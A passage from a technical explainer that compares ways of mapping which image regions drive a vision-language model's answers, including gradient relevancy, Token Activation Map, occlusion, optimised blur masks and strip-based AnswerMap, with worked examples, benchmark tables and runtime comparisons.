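where Ā now holds the averaged products. As the review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes, R starts as an identity matrix within each modality and as zeros between modalities. A LLaVA-style decoder handles the image and text as one sequence, so it needs only one matrix, which starts as the identity.

The method takes one run of the model plus a backward pass to compute the gradients, which uses extra memory. *AnswerMap* reports up to 47% more memory use for Qwen3-VL-4B. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If the dog's face and its lead are each enough for the answer, a slight change in attention to either may hardly affect the score.

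*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extends the approach from a single output to a whole free-form response. According to *AnswerMap*, it combines gradient-weighted attention across layers. The resulting map is useful for asking which image regions a paragraph drew on, but because it covers the whole response, it can't show which region belongs to which word. Like the relevancy method, GLIMPSE needs access to the model's internals and gradients.

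### Comparing image tokens with the output word

The Token Activation Map of Li and colleagues multiplies the final vector of each image token by the vector that the output layer uses to score a given word, and sets negative scores to zero. A patch's score for "dog" is, in effect, how strongly the model would predict "dog" if it had to predict the next word at that patch. The method uses neither attention weights nor gradients.

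These raw maps tend to highlight objects mentioned earlier in the text. In an example from Qwen2-VL-2B, the map for "fork" is also bright on the plate, because "plate" came first. Li and colleagues therefore average the maps of the earlier tokens, weighting each by its relevance to the current token, and subtract a scaled version of the result. The scale s is the one that leaves the smallest squared difference. Suppose "plate" is the only relevant earlier word:

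| | Fork | Plate | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map for "fork" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Map for "plate" | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "fork" minus 0.944 × "plate" | 3.06 | −0.78 | 0.06 |
| After setting negatives to zero | 3.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The corrected map highlights the fork. However, if the model recognised the fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the subtraction has removed evidence that the model used.

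A filter then smooths out isolated bright dots. It sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to those near the median. An object that covers a single patch could disappear along with the noise.

Li and colleagues scored maps on captioned photographs with outlined objects. The object score measures how well a noun's map overlaps the object's outline. The function-word score is the share of the map that stays dark for words such as "is" and "the". The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

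| Method, on Qwen2-VL-2B | Object score (%) | Function-word score (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Activation Map | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.1 |
| Same projection, without subtraction or filter | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Attention | 8.2 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 96.5 | 10.83 |

Rollout scores 96.5% on function words because its maps are dark for nearly every word, and a completely black map would score 100%. Its maps for nouns are dark too, so its object score is only 5.74%. Li and colleagues also include pronouns among the words that should have dark maps, but a model captioning a photograph may need visual information about a person to choose between "his" and "her".

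All these scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues reject deletion tests for VLMs because hiding part of an image can change the generated text. Measuring the probability of the original answer largely avoids this problem.

A stronger reason to doubt that the map explains the answer is that no other position uses the image tokens' final vectors, so changing them would not change the answer. These vectors can still be informative, because they are built from earlier vectors that the text positions did use. But in a model that places the image before the question, the raw map for a given word is the same whatever the user asks, and the question affects the final map only through the subtraction.

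The method is convenient for quickly checking what the image tokens contain. It takes one run of the model and works with fast attention software that never stores the attention weights, but it needs the model's internal vectors.

### A related method from image generators

In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) also compare vectors, but in Flux, a model that generates images from text. They add a vector for each concept of interest, such as "cat" or "sky", and update it with information from the image in every layer. No information passes from the concepts to the image, so adding them doesn't change the picture. They then compare the attention step's output at each patch with its output for each concept.

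The maps were tested against hand-drawn outlines by passing real photographs with added noise through Flux. Their average overlap with the outlines was then compared with that of raw attention weights from the same model.

| Photographs | Raw attention (%) | ConceptAttention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation, mostly one main object | 59.90 | 71.04 |
| PascalVOC, several kinds of object | 27.04 | 51.39 |

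The larger gap for photographs with several kinds of object suggests that attention outputs separate objects better. Both scores measure plausibility. The method also depends on a list of concepts. A softmax normalizes each patch's values across that list, so adding "grass" can change the map for "dog".

The result may not carry over to VLMs. In Flux, image and text tokens attend to each other, but in a LLaVA-style decoder, image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them.

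### Hiding one cell at a time

Occlusion requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It divides the image into cells, covers one cell, measures how much the probability of the answer falls, and repeats this for every cell. An 8 × 8 map takes 65 runs, one for each cell and one for the intact image. If covering the cell that contains the dog's head lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.40, that cell gets a value of 0.55.

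This value is easy to interpret because it measures the effect of an actual change to the image. It can still miss redundant evidence, such as the dog's face and lead, because covering one leaves the other visible. Larger covers that hide both would detect such evidence but make the map coarser.

Another way to deal with such combinations is to hide many random parts of the image at once. RISE, one such method, needs 4,000 to 8,000 runs per map, according to *AnswerMap*. At the speed of *AnswerMap*'s occlusion runs on Qwen3-VL-4B, that would take roughly two to four minutes.

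### Searching for the best region to blur

Xing and colleagues search for the region directly. Their mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, where 1 leaves it sharp and 0 replaces it with a fully blurred version. They look for the mask that minimises

f(M) − f(1 − M) + g(M)

where f is the model's confidence in the selected words of its answer. The first term is low if blurring the region destroys the answer. The second rewards masks for which the region alone, with everything else blurred, restores the answer. The penalty g keeps the blurred region small and its edges smooth.

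The search adjusts the mask in many small steps, using gradients through the whole model. It took 7.4 seconds per example on average. Using separate masks for deletion and insertion gave slightly better scores but took 19.1 seconds. Because the mask acts on the image itself, the method also works for models with several image encoders, where internal features are difficult to match to image regions.

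The next table gives deletion and insertion scores for two 7B models. Xing and colleagues rescale these scores using the model's scores for the original and blurred images. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, MMVP | LLaVA-1.5, CV-Bench | LLaVA-OneVision, MMVP | LLaVA-OneVision, CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.305 / 0.778 | 0.295 / 0.924 |
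| Iterated integrated attributions (gradient-based) | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.660 / 0.553 |
| Grad-CAM (gradient-based) | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.443 / 0.562 |
| Relevancy map | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.869 / 0.461 | 0.528 / 0.589 | 0.594 / 0.630 |

The optimised mask scores best in every comparison, but it has an advantage because its search optimises almost exactly what the scores measure. The ranking of the other methods changes between models. Iterated integrated attributions nearly match the mask on LLaVA-1.5 but have the worst deletion scores on LLaVA-OneVision.

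Xing and colleagues also kept only questions for which the image clearly mattered to every model, which left 35% of MMVP and 34% of CV-Bench. They acknowledge that the search may fail when blurring the image barely changes the answer, since there may be no region to find.

The masks often look wrong to people. On one set of questions, the LLaVA-1.5 masks had a rank correlation of −0.20 with human attention maps, which show where people looked. Xing and colleagues don't count this against the method.

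### Asking about rows and columns

*AnswerMap* reduces the number of runs by showing the model whole strips. It cuts the image into K rows and K columns, presents each strip on its own and asks whether it contains the thing described in the query. The strip's score is

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers. The value of a cell is its row's score multiplied by its column's score. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, about a quarter as many as occlusion.

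Suppose the query is "a dog" and the dog is in the top right of a 2 × 2 grid. The headings give made-up scores for the strips.

| | Left column (0.2) | Right column (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Bottom row (0.1) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The peak is in the right place. If the image had two dogs, one in the top left and one in the bottom right, every strip would contain a dog and might score 0.9.

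| | Left column (0.9) | Right column (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bottom row (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The top-right and bottom-left peaks are false. The map would look the same if the dogs were in those two cells instead. Combining grids of different sizes doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the combined map is still a row profile multiplied by a column profile. Showing the model each bright cell separately would help. Two dogs in the same row don't produce false peaks, because their columns cross that row only where the dogs are.

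Finer grids don't always help. On 296 descriptions of objects, the map's brightness at the model's own point was 1.46 standard deviations above average with six strips in each direction, but 0.22 with forty. A very thin strip may not contain enough of an object for the model to recognise it.

The method needs only the probabilities of the first answer token, so it works on closed models whose API provides them, such as GPT-6-sol, which *AnswerMap* tests. Every score comes from a strip, and *AnswerMap* argues that this guarantees reliance on the image. The guarantee applies to the map, but the original answer may still have come from text alone. The map's highest value couldn't predict whether the answer needed the image (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

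The map also depends on the query, not the answer. If the model is asked what animal is in the picture, the map is the same whether it replies "A dog" or "A sheep". Using "a dog" as the query shows where the model recognises a dog when asked about one, but it may have used different evidence for its original answer.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

Occlusion tests whether the model needs a region to give its answer when the rest of the image is visible, while *AnswerMap* tests whether a strip is enough for recognition on its own. The difference matters most when the evidence is in two places, A and B. In this simplified table, 1 means the test marks A as important.

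| Evidence | Hide A, keep B | Show A, hide B |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both A and B | 1 | 0 |

The dog's face and lead illustrate the first row, since occlusion could miss both and strips could reveal them. For the second row, suppose the question is whether two cars at opposite corners are the same colour. Hiding either car makes the question unanswerable, so occlusion should mark both, but no single strip contains enough to answer it. *AnswerMap* might still find the cars, because its prompt is about what is present in a strip, not the answer to the question.

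The mask is optimised to cover a region that passes both tests. It can mark the face and the lead together, or the two cars together, because it isn't limited to one cell at a time.

### Choosing a method

The table lists the question each method is best suited to. The mask's number of runs depends on how many steps the search takes.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
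| Where did one layer's attention weight go? | Attention map | Attention weights | 1 |
| Where could attention have carried information from? | Rollout | Attention weights in all layers | 1 |
| Where would a small change in attention affect this word's score? | Relevancy map | Weights and gradients | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Which image tokens point towards this word? | Token Activation Map | Internal vectors and output layer | 1 |
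| Which single cell does the answer need? | Occlusion | Output probabilities | 65 for 8 × 8 |
| Where does the model recognise this object? | *AnswerMap* | Output probabilities | 16 for 8 × 8 |
| Which small region is both needed and enough? | Optimised mask | Gradients through to the image | Many |

Occlusion or the optimised mask is the best starting point for finding which part of the photograph produced an answer, because both measure how altering parts of the image changes that answer. Occlusion is simpler and works without access to the model's internals. The mask is worth the extra effort when the evidence may be spread over several places.

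A method that runs the model fewer times can still take longer. On Qwen3-VL-4B, rollout took 0.59 seconds per image, while *AnswerMap*'s 16 short questions took 0.41. A single layer's attention map took 0.07 seconds and occlusion took 1.80. At those speeds, 10,000 images would take about 12 minutes with the attention map and five hours with occlusion.

A quick attention map is therefore still a sensible first step when the weights are available and the aim is to find something to test. It can show that most of the attention is on padding, or suggest a region nobody had considered. The map should come from a layer that affects the model's answers, often a middle layer. Testing a suggested region then takes only two more runs per image, one with that region hidden and one with a random region of the same size hidden.
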